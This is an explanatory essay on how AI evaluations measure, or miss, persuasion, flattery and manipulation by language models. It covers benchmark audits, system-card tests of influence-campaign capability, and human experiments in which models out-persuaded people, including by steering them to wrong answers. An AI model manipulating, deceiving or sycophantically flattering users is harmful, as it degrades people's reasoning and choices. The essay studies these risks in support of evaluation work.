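# Why Evaluators Miss Social and Persuasive Competence in AI Systems

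## Social competence and how AI abilities are tested

AI evaluation means testing what an AI system can do and how it tends to behave. Developers use the results to compare models and decide what to release, and governments and outside researchers use them to judge risk. Much of this testing relies on answers that a machine can check. For example, if a language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot, which produces text in response to text) writes a function to sort a list of names, a test program runs the function on a few hundred lists and compares the output with the correct order. The function passes or fails, and repeating the check on the next model takes almost no effort.

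Suppose the same model then spends ten minutes trying to convince a woman to get a flu vaccination. The transcript may contain accurate figures and patient replies to her objections, but these don't settle whether the model persuaded her, which depends on whether she ends up thinking or acting differently. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) argues that a test of the model's text alone cannot detect successful manipulation, because an attempt succeeds only when a human changes their view. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) draws a broader contrast between standard benchmarks, which use tasks with verifiable answers such as proofs and exam questions, and effects on people, which depend on the user, the context and the course of the interaction. Researchers can measure those effects, but they need human participants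 to do so.

### Four skills

Social competence in AI systems is the ability to get results through people. (Psychologists use the phrase more broadly, for all the skills a person needs to get along in society.) This ability consists mostly of four skills.

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, as when a daughter talks her elderly father into giving up his car keys. Flattery means winning goodwill or agreement by telling people what they like to hear. For example, an employee might praise the boss's muddled plan a week before the pay review. Reading people means working out what they think, feel or want from what they say and do, as when a host hears a guest mention the time, realises the guest wants to leave, and fetches the coats. Coalition-building means getting several people with different interests to act together. A tenant who wants the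 lift repaired might win over the ground-floor neighbours, who never use it, by promising to help them get the broken gate fixed. They could then all go to the landlord with one list of demands. Coalition-building also involves negotiation, since each neighbour wants something in return.

These skills overlap, since a tenant has to read her neighbours before she can persuade them, but they differ in how they can be tested. A reading of a person can be right or wrong (a guest either wanted to leave or didn't), so an evaluator can often write down the correct answer beforehand. Persuasion and flattery have no correct answer, only an effect on someone else, and coalition-building can only be observed among several parties.

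### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

"Persuasion" covers both honest argument and dishonest tactics, and evaluators differ on where to draw the line between them. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as any influence on belief or action that a person could in theory resist, which excludes coercion. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making, and deception is manipulation that instils a false belief.

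The daughter could do any of these. She could show her father the optician's report, which would be rational persuasion. She could try to make him feel guilty by telling him that a good grandfather would have stopped driving years ago. Or she could falsely claim that the insurer has cancelled his policy. She might well do all three in a real conversation, and El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about his body. Rational persuasion can also lead to a bad outcome, for example when sound reasons convince someone to cook a nutritious meal for a child who turns out to be allergic to it.

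Philosophers have not settled what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most theories into three groups, each of which has trouble with familiar cases. Some theorists hold that manipulation bypasses reason, often by staying hidden, but nagging and guilt trips are obvious. Others treat it as trickery, which leaves out peer pressure. Those who describe it as pressure short of coercion mostly claim to cover only some of its forms. Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers more cases but doesn't explain what the two have in common.

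An evaluator can't wait for this debate to end, and so has to pick a working definition, and the choice affects the results. Akbulut and colleagues, who work mostly at Google DeepMind, look for eight tactics:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

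The eight do not include charm, the first tactic in the encyclopedia's list of everyday manipulation. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter its user beyond what the facts support, among the subtler forms of manipulation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses a much broader definition, treating any significant shift in opinion as successful "persuasion and manipulation", so a model that convinced people using only accurate evidence would score as dangerous.

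Akbulut and colleagues consider manipulation a harm in itself, whatever happens next, because it subverts a person's reasoning. By their account, the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. If a chatbot frightens a man into buying a harmless vitamin, it has manipulated him in their view, but the Act probably doesn't prohibit what it did.

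### Capability and propensity

A capability evaluation tests what a system can do. A propensity is how often the system shows a behaviour, such as a manipulative tactic, under given conditions. The ability to flatter is a capability, while sycophancy is a propensity, so a model might be able to flatter expertly but almost never do so.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". The paper also separates competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it). This distinction matters for persuasion because a model trained to decline political advocacy will do badly on a test of it, whatever its competence. An evaluator who relies on that test alone learns about the model's training but very little about its competence.

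Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, express the difference mathematically. For a capability, more is always better. In the standard model the chance of success on a task is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here *θ* is the system's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the task, and *a* sets how sharply the success rate rises as ability passes difficulty. A system whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. With *a* = 1, a system two units above the difficulty succeeds about 88% of the time, and the success rate never falls as ability increases.

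For a propensity, too much can be as bad as too little. So they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling:

P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, and l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band that suits the task. The constant A scales the curve so that it peaks at 1 in the middle of the band. With a further adjustment for narrow bands, the chance of success is about one half at either limit. Sycophancy is one such tendency they name. For example, a model disagrees with a user who is right if it has too little sycophancy, and endorses a ruinous business plan if it has too much.

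Capability and propensity also interact. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a system with strong communication skills and a low tendency to manipulate, which is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks than its skills alone would suggest. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which lists psychological manipulation among the dangerous capabilities, calls for assessing both, because capability shows what harm is possible and propensity shows how likely it is. Persuasion has a complication that coding does not, because a model can attempt manipulation often without influencing anyone. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measure propensity (the share of responses that contain a manipulative tactic) separately from efficacy (whether people's beliefs or behaviour changed).

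### Five instruments

Evaluators have five main instruments for measuring any of this, and the vaccination conversation shows how far apart they are.

An answer-key benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known correct answers, scored by the share the model gets right. It could test whether the model recognises from a line of dialogue that the woman is afraid of needles. *The Social Gaze of LLMs* (2025), a literature review, describes this as the usual way to test social intelligence: evaluators turn emotion recognition or intent prediction into a classification task and report a single accuracy figure.

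In a controlled experiment with people, researchers randomly assign volunteers either to talk with the model or to do something else, then compare the groups' opinions or actions. This is the only one of the five instruments that lets researchers observe people changing their minds. It is the slowest and most expensive, and it needs ethical safeguards.

A preference rating is a person's judgment of which of two answers is better, or a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one answer. Developers collect these in bulk to rank and train models. The woman might give the vaccination conversation a thumbs-up because it was kind and well informed, and still not book an appointment.

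A model judge is an AI model that grades another model's output against written instructions. Akbulut and colleagues use one to find manipulative tactics in transcripts, and they checked its verdicts against several thousand human annotations. This kind of judge can detect an attempt at manipulation, but it can't determine whether the attempt affected the woman's later decision, which is not in the transcript.

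A simulated person is an AI model that plays the user or the person being persuaded. An evaluator can run thousands of conversations with simulated people overnight without exposing anyone to manipulation. These conversations are more informative when the simulated people closely resemble the real people they represent.

### Measuring a persuasive effect

Experiments with people usually report a persuasive effect, which is a subtraction:

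persuasive effect = mean outcome in the treatment group − mean outcome in the control group.

Suppose 200 people rate their agreement with the statement "The city centre should be closed to cars" from 0 to 100. A hundred of them, chosen at random, then talk with a model that argues in favour (the treatment group), while the other hundred talk with a model about cooking (the control group). Both groups average 50 beforehand. Afterwards the treatment group averages 61 and the control group 53, so the persuasive effect is 61 − 53 = 8 points, which researchers usually call percentage points on a scale like this.

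Without the control group, the researchers would have compared 61 with 50 and reported an effect of 11 points. But people who had talked only about cooking also moved, by 3 points. Perhaps the question made them think, or a news story broke that week. People who give an extreme answer the first time also tend to give a milder one the second. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so these influences act on both, and subtracting the control group's change removes them. The subtraction does not remove every bias, because participants who have just heard ten minutes of argument can guess which answer the researchers hope for, and some will give it.

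The meaning of a measured effect also depends on what the control group does. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had the control group chat about a neutral, non-political topic. The survey experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) likewise used a chatbot conversation on an unrelated subject, and *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) gave control readers informational text on topics such as coral reefs and lighthouses. These three studies compare persuasion with no persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues instead gave their control group information cards that leaned towards one side. Their comparison measures what a conversation with the model adds to one-sided reading, so a result of zero would mean that the model did no better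 than the cards, which may themselves have been persuasive. Figures from the two designs are therefore not directly comparable.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) applies the same subtraction to behaviour as well as attitudes, because earlier research in other fields found that the two do not always change together. In another invented example, if 30% of the treatment group and 20% of the control group sign a petition, the effect is 10 percentage points. Some researchers, including Akbulut and colleagues, instead report an odds ratio, which can make the same result sound rather different. The odds of signing are 30 to 70 in the treatment group and 20 to 80 in the control group, and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.7.

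An average also doesn't show how the change is spread among people. An average effect of 8 points could come from everyone moving by 8, or from one person in five moving by 40 while the rest don't change.

### Three ways for a skill to go missing

Social competence can drop out of an evaluation at several points, and "missing" has three senses that call for different remedies.

Sometimes no test of social competence exists. *Model Medicine* (2026) argues that the major benchmarks overwhelmingly target language, logic, mathematics and coding, and that social intelligence is under no pressure to improve because nobody measures it. The claim about pressure is more doubtful, since a developer who trains a model on preference ratings may be strengthening its flattery without having any benchmark for flattery.

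In the next sense of "miss," a test picks up the skill but evaluators record it as something else. If raters prefer an answer partly because it praised them, evaluators count the flattery as quality or helpfulness. Conversely, when a model declines to argue for a position, a careless evaluator may record it as unable to persuade. More testing with the same instrument would only repeat the mistake.

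Finally, evaluators may measure the skill correctly without anyone treating it as dangerous. A developer might run a sound experiment and publish the persuasive effect, but have no threshold for it in its safety framework, the published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tracks and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. This choice may be defensible. Persuasion is an ordinary part of life, and El-Sayed and colleagues point out that people willingly seek it out from tutors and weight-loss services. A threshold would also need a number, and it is not obvious how many percentage points of opinion change are dangerous, or whether to count people who changed their minds for good reasons. Researchers can't settle this by causing serious harm and measuring it, because that would be unethical.

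Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, providers must nonetheless always assess harmful manipulation, alongside loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The European Commission says that part of the code is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

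## Which abilities get tests

The EU's code of practice specifies some of the abilities that a few large companies should test, but researchers and developers create most tests on their own initiative. Which abilities they choose depends on what they think intelligence is, how much a test costs, and what a developer gains from a good score.

### The everyday idea of intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that social skill is part of intelligence because it also comes from the brain, and noted that chimpanzees don't become chief executives. He said the word "intelligence" makes people think of book learning. They picture a brilliant professor who is poor and a rich chief executive who is only fairly clever, so social skill seems separate from intelligence. He worried that people with this narrow idea will underestimate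 what a very intelligent machine could do.

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. Patel writes that if intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. He thinks their power comes from the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to work with them. Training AI systems on tasks like coding therefore doesn't give them much of what makes people powerful, though he accepts that a digital mind could have those skills too.

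Neither writer studied evaluators. Yudkowsky was describing how people use the word "intelligence," long before companies tested chatbots for release. That usage is a plausible reason for someone measuring intelligence to write a physics exam, but he doesn't show that anyone did so for that reason. Patel's argument applies more directly to testing, because if he is right, a high coding score is poor evidence of social competence. But he relies on examples that mix skill with position. People obey a president partly because of the office, whoever holds it. An experiment in which a model talks to strangers would also miss the power that comes from holding an office.

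### What a test costs

To rerun an automatically graded test, an evaluator pays only for the model's answers. A persuasion study also needs paid listeners. Suppose 1,000 people each talk with a model for 14 minutes, and the researchers pay them £12 an hour (an assumed rate). The listeners' pay comes to

1,000 × (14 ÷ 60) × £12 = £2,800,

or £2.80 a conversation. This is less than many people would guess, and an automated test can cost more. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, puts the cost of running Anthropic's Fable 5.2 at $26.54 per task on its general index, with each task taking 44 minutes. Fable was the most expensive of the 73 models in that comparison, so the figure is an extreme one. Still, the listener is not always the costly part.

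But a study requires more than the £2,800. A control group of the same size, talking about something neutral for the same time, doubles the pay to £5,600. Recruitment platforms charge fees, and some participants drop out. An ethics committee has to approve the study, which may take a while if the model will be trying to manipulate people, and the researchers have to give participants an explanation afterwards. When a new version of the model comes out, the researchers have to start again with new participants. They may also need a new control group, since opinion on the topic could have changed.

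A thousand conversations also buy less precision than one might expect. Suppose people's answers on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 25 points. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is

25 × √(2 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 1.1 points,

which gives a 95% margin of about 2.2 points either way. This is enough to show that an effect of 8 points is real, but not to tell a model with an effect of 8 from a successor with an effect of 10. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 2,450 conversations with each model, or £6,860 in listeners' pay per model. Detecting a difference of one point would take four times as many. Asking people's opinions beforehand and adjusting for them brings these numbers down, but the study still grows quickly as the differences of interest shrink.

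None of these sums is large for a company that trains the most capable models. A university group may be unable to afford to test every new release, but cost can't explain why a big developer wouldn't. Delay is probably a bigger obstacle for the developer, because a study that takes two months may describe a model that customers no longer use. Using simulated people would remove most of the delay but make the tests somewhat less realistic.

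Evaluators also prefer easy tests in areas other than social skill. In the blog post *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, a researcher who works on AI for patients complains that people who test coding often pick HumanEval, a simple benchmark, over SWE-bench, which is more meaningful but complicated and expensive to run. If complexity and expense affect which tests people choose in coding, they could also explain the shortage of persuasion studies, without a reason specific to persuasion.

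### Training for the published tests

Once a test is public, developers have a reason to train for it. Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation*, model this as a game. An evaluator publishes a set of tasks, and a developer then picks the model that scores best on them. Society cares about a wider set, and its benefit from a model θ is

u(θ) = Σ μ(f) · f(θ),

where f(θ) is the model's score on task f, μ(f) is how much that task matters, and the sum runs over every task. Truong and colleagues prove that if the evaluator knows only some of the tasks, no fixed, published test can guarantee the best result for society. The proof adds a task that the evaluator doesn't know about, makes it matter a lot, and supposes that a different model does best on it. The developer has no reason to pick that model.

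Suppose a model has coding ability c and ability p at reading people, and the developer's limited budget for the two means that c² + p² can't exceed 1. If the only published test is in coding, the developer chooses c = 1 and p = 0, which gives an average ability of 0.5. Splitting the budget evenly would make both abilities, and therefore their average, about 0.71.

Truong and colleagues suggest grading each model on an unannounced task drawn at random. A developer who can't predict the task does best by preparing for every task that might come up. This only helps with abilities the developer thinks an evaluator might test, so it would do nothing for negotiation if nobody expected a negotiation test. Each round also reveals more of the evaluator's task pool, so the evaluator has to keep adding tasks from neglected areas. That can be slow. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a benchmark suite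 from Stanford, added about 20 benchmarks in five years while researchers were producing hundreds a year.

All of this comes from proofs and simulations, and Truong and colleagues did not observe any developer changing its training. There is some testimony that developers do respond to benchmarks. In *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, a talk on benchmark quality, Reuel says that benchmarks help steer training decisions. *Benchmarks distract us from what matters* describes a cycle that starts before training, in which few people want benchmarks for emotional skill, so the skill seems less important, and even fewer people want them. Its author tried and failed to get support for building one, even though language models kept producing text that upset patients.

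The neglect of persuasion might be an advantage. *Strategic Evaluation* assumes that a higher score on any task is better for society, which is reasonable for reading a patient's mood but doubtful for changing voters' minds. A public leaderboard for persuasion would reward the companies that made their models most persuasive. Someone who worries about manipulation could sensibly want the tests run in private, without rewarding the top score.

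### What the audits counted

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) made the broadest count, in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* They covered 43 benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks in total, for AI agents (models that act step by step in an environment such as a web browser). They used a language model to match a sample of the tasks to O\*NET, the US government's database of what people do in their jobs. The model's matches agreed with human annotators' about 90% of the time.

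Computing and mathematics account for only 7.6% of US employment but dominate the benchmarks. Management gets 1.4% of the examples and legal work 0.3%, even though most of the tasks in both are digital. Wang and colleagues also report minimal coverage of "interacting with others", one of O\*NET's four broad groups of work activities, though almost every occupation involves it. The benchmarks concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which make up 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when each job is weighted by how much it depends on the activity.

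Wang and colleagues label two of the 43 benchmarks as social, Sotopia with 3,860 tasks and STSS with 40. Together they contain 5.4% of all the tasks. ColBench, a software benchmark, has 20,020. Task counts are a crude measure, since some benchmarks contain thousands of very similar items, but the social share of benchmarks is similar, at 4.7%.

The audit probably understates how much social testing exists. It leaves out experiments with volunteers and single-step question sets, the usual format for tests of emotion recognition. The O\*NET group is also wider than social competence, because it includes administrative work such as staffing. Wang and colleagues blame the imbalance on "methodological convenience", meaning that benchmark designers favour work they can describe in a few instructions and check easily. They inferred this from the pattern and did not ask the designers. They also grant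 that software skill may speed up other kinds of work, which is a fair reason to test it heavily.

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) sorted 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that the EU's code tells developers to consider. They found 642 questions, or 0.3%, that touch on the capacity to manipulate, persuade or deceive, compared with 31 on offensive hacking, 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and none on evading human oversight. By these figures, social competence is neglected, but less so than the other three dangers. However, the comparison understates how much hacking and weapons are tested, because the six benchmarks are mostly general exams and developers have separate tests for those two areas. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, both use a biology test called SecureBio, which was not among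 the six.

The same audit also contains a figure that points the other way. Prandi and colleagues report 88.2% coverage for the risk of "harmful manipulation". They reached it by adding up the questions on everything they thought might contribute to that risk:

| What the questions test | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to state falsehoods ("hallucination") | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
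| Handling images, sound and other media | 9,502 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Misalignment with human intent | 813 |

Questions about manipulation itself make up less than 0.4% of the total. Most of the rest come from MMLU, a large set of exam questions on academic subjects, where a wrong answer counts as a hallucination. A mistake on a chemistry question therefore adds to the evidence on manipulation. The headline figure alone would make manipulation look like the best-tested of the four main risks.

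Even the 642 questions should be treated with some caution. A language model sorted them, and Prandi and colleagues checked its sorting against 597 questions that experts had labelled. At the rates they report, a sample of that size would contain only two or three questions on manipulation, so the check gives little evidence of how well the model recognised them. All 642 also come from answer-key benchmarks, so none of them measures a persuasive effect.

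Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, selected their tests more carefully. Their public dashboard grades 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks, divided among the EU code's four main risks. The tests deliberately include one of these, harmful manipulation, though the team acknowledges that coverage is uneven. Seven of the nine developers get their worst safety score on this risk. Anthropic's models, for example, average 59.8 out of 100 on manipulation and 85.7 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The scores measure how models respond to written prompts and scenarios, not how they affect people.

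One check by Emmerson and colleagues gives some support to the claim that manipulation is harder to test. They reworded each item, or placed it in a longer scenario, so that models couldn't rely on having seen it in training. A human rater judged that the new version still tested the same harm in 83% of sampled cases overall, but manipulation had the lowest rate of the four risks. Wording and context seem to matter more in judging whether a message is manipulative than in judging whether a request is for a nerve agent.

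### What Anthropic reports at launch

Developers usually release a new model with a launch announcement, which describes the model's strengths to customers, and a system card, which reports the developer's safety tests.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces a single model in two versions with different safeguards. It opens with improvements in coding, reasoning and vision, and its examples include software migrations, two open problems in black hole physics, and a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The headings about abilities cover coding, cybersecurity, and science and engineering, but no social skills. The opening comes closest to one when it mentions that testers found the new models communicate more clearly. The results table from Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.5 launch, which Reuel used as an example, had figures for skills such as agentic coding and novel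 problem solving.

The system cards do report one kind of social test, which examines whether a model could run an influence campaign. Anthropic gives it to a "helpful-only" version of the model, which it has not trained to refuse. In the card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports that this version stayed well below the capability needed to run an operation by itself, and that the fully trained model refused. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored higher, in the range that Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic added that the test relied on simulation and appeared saturated, meaning that scores were too near the top to be informative. The card for Mythos 5.2 also covers malicious influence campaigns, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz's (2026) review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

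The three Anthropic system cards all cover influence campaigns, but the announcement has no social skill in its headings. Social ability appears in these documents as a possible misuse rather than a selling point. Testing for influence campaigns is reasonable in a safety document, but it doesn't measure how well the model would settle a pay dispute or persuade one anxious person. Anthropic's practice also can't be generalized to OpenAI or Google, since each company has its own criteria for which risks to track.

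### Would a general test do?

This may not matter much if models that are better at coding and science are also better with people, because a general score would then already reflect social ability and a separate test would be redundant. Yudkowsky's argument lends this some support, since a mind that is better at thinking in general should also be better at thinking about people. A reader of Patel's essay similarly replied that an AI trained on the right data could combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people.

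The dashboard by Emmerson and colleagues builds in a version of this assumption. Users can adjust a model's safety score for how capable it is, using the formula

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w,

where s is the safety score, c is the model's result on Artificial Analysis's general index, and w is the weight the user gives to capability. Take two models that both score 60 on manipulation, with w set at 0.5. If one has a general score of 40, its adjusted score remains 60. If the other has a general score of 65, its adjusted score falls to about 46. The second model looks more dangerous as a manipulator because it is better at general tasks, although nobody has measured whether it is more persuasive.

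Two findings hint that the assumption is too simple. In records of agents at work, Wang and colleagues found that agents did best on self-contained activities and struggled to coordinate with others, particularly on simpler tasks. Truong and colleagues needed eight underlying skills to describe how 48 AI models did on a single set of exam questions. Neither finding is decisive, because agents could be worse at social tasks than at coding and still improve at both together, and one of the eight skills might account for most of the differences between models.

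What would settle it is a study that measures both things in the same models. Researchers could take twenty models of varied general ability, measure each one's persuasive effect on real people, and fit a line:

E = α + βg + ε.

Here E is a model's persuasive effect, g is its general score, α and β are the line's starting height and slope, and ε is the part of the effect that the general score fails to predict. The size of ε matters more than the slope. If the line predicts an effect of 8 points for a new model, the developer can probably skip the persuasion study when such predictions are rarely wrong by more than a point, but not when the true figure could as easily be 4 or 12. The spread of ε would first have to be corrected for sampling error. With 1,000 listeners and 1,000 controls per model, and the same spread of answers as before, ε would vary by about 1.1 points even if general ability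 explained all the real differences between models. The other skills would need their own lines, because general ability might predict skill at reading people well but negotiation poorly.

Even if general scores usually tracked persuasiveness closely, they could fail to do so for a model trained specifically to persuade. To check, researchers could make two copies of a model, train one further on persuasion, and test both. If the trained copy persuaded people more but its general score stayed the same, that score would not reflect the change.

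## What experiments with real people show about AI persuasion

There is a reasonable argument for expecting language models to be bad at persuasion. They learn about people mostly from what people have written, and then from training that rewards the answers people prefer. This may teach them to predict what someone will think or do, but it gives them hardly any practice at trying to change a particular person's mind and finding out whether it worked. That practice also looks hard to provide. Developers could let models practise on other models, which may not react as people do, or pay a great many people to listen, which would probably be expensive. If this argument is right, models could become excellent at mathematics while remaining socially clumsy.

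The argument that models will be socially clumsy could fail if general intelligence brings social skill with it, or if a model can persuade people without much social skill, just by knowing more than they do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the opposite prediction in October 2023, when he wrote that he expected superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence (quoted in Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). Experiments with people have mostly contradicted the prediction of clumsiness, although much of the models' advantage seems to come from supplying more information, faster, than a person can.

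### From a tie to a lead

The early experiments found a tie. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies that had appeared by May 2025 and compared models directly with human persuaders. The studies had 17,422 participants, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. To put different scales on the same footing, they used a measure called Hedges' g, which is roughly

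g = (mean outcome with AI − mean outcome with humans) ÷ standard deviation.

The result was g = 0.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If people's answers had a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, an effect of this size would be half a point.

The studies disagreed much more than chance would explain, and seven of the 12 estimates came from one-off messages rather than conversations. Tadepalli writes that most of the variation was due to the AI model, the format and the topic, and that this is why newer studies, with stronger models in live conversation, find AI ahead. The meta-analysis is weaker evidence for this than it sounds. None of the three factors was significant by itself, and fitting all three at once to 12 estimates will explain a lot of the variation almost regardless of whether the factors have any real effect.

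*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about format. In its experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, some participants read a 200-word message and others talked with the model that wrote it. Talking with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points further than reading its message did, and talking with GPT-4.5 moved them 3.6 points further. The messages alone moved people 6 to 7 points, so a study that tested only messages would have missed about a third of the models' persuasive effect.

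Another weakness of many early comparisons was that the human persuaders had little reason to try hard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz takers for correct answers to ten questions, each with two options. Some took the quiz alone. The rest chatted with either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose task was to steer them to the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. The human persuaders also earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were pushing.

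Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the answer a human argued for 59.9% of the time. These rates don't isolate the effect of persuasion, because people working alone got 70.2% of the questions right, so someone arguing for the right answer would often have succeeded without saying anything. The change in accuracy from that baseline is more informative. Claude raised accuracy to 82.4% when arguing for right answers and lowered it to 55.1% when arguing for wrong ones, while humans raised it to 78.0% and lowered it to 62.4%. Claude was therefore more persuasive in both directions, and its arguments for wrong answers reduced accuracy by about twice as much as the humans' did (15.1 points against 7.8).

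The AI's lead over human persuaders depended on the model. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, the AI was significantly ahead only when it argued for wrong answers. Liu and colleagues had to compare it with human persuaders from the first experiment, so quiz takers were not randomly assigned to the AI or a human. Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz. It began at about 13 points and fell by roughly a point with each question, which would leave it at about 4 points by the tenth. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer, so quiz takers may have been learning to distrust it.

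### Against champions and professionals

The humans in that quiz were ordinary online workers who typed only about 14 words per question. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with much stronger human persuaders in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, which covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 persuadees (the people being persuaded). In the three experiments on opinions, each persuadee rated a UK policy position from 0 to 100. A web platform then randomly matched them with a human persuader, an AI persuader, or an AI that chatted about a neutral topic. Nobody told persuadees whether their partner was human. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and afterwards the persuadees rated the position again.

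To estimate the effects, the team fitted a model of the form

rating after = a + b × (rating before) + issue + group + c × (earlier conversations) + persuader + persuadee + error.

The "group" term is the effect of each kind of persuader compared with the neutral chat. The terms for individual persuaders and persuadees account for some people being more convincing, or more easily convinced, than others. This matters because most persuadees had more than one conversation.

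The AI side had six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all instructed to rely on information. The human side had four groups. The random laypeople came from Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 Prolific workers who had competed in a four-round persuasion tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four of them were world champions. The debaters chose the issues that every group argued about. The canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers.

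| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | 3 hours of tournament practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |

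In every row, the last two columns add up to the AI's effect, about 13 points. All the groups could win bonuses, with a top prize of £1,000 for everyone except the random laypeople. Selected laypeople and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, set so that someone as persuasive as the AI would get £15. The debaters averaged about £8.50.

Because an average can hide a few exceptional individuals, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect for each of 275 human persuaders. None exceeded the AI's average. The most persuasive human, a debater, scored 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI in that analysis. Their method pulls each person's estimate towards the group average, which makes outliers rarer, but a version without this adjustment also gave no good evidence that any human beat the AI. The AI was also better at winning over opponents. Of the people who initially opposed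 the position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

The fourth experiment tested whether people would donate money. Earlier research had found that conversations full of information are good at changing opinions but less good at getting people to act politically, so the AI might have lost its lead here. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen of its canvassers competed with Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain what a donation achieves. The people being persuaded could then each give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. More people donated after talking with the AI, and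 those who donated gave more. However, giving away part of an unexpected £1 is a much smaller commitment than setting up a monthly payment.

### Why the AI won

Hackenburg and colleagues first tried to make the human debaters more persuasive. Forty-three of them came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims per conversation. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

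The team then slowed the AI down. The debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. One version of the AI therefore had to wait about 92 seconds before each reply and average 51 words. Models are not good at writing to an exact length, so the researchers adjusted the requested length each day using

target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p),

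where E is the length they wanted on average, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already finished. Suppose a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations. Its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 45 words, which would bring the overall average back to 51.

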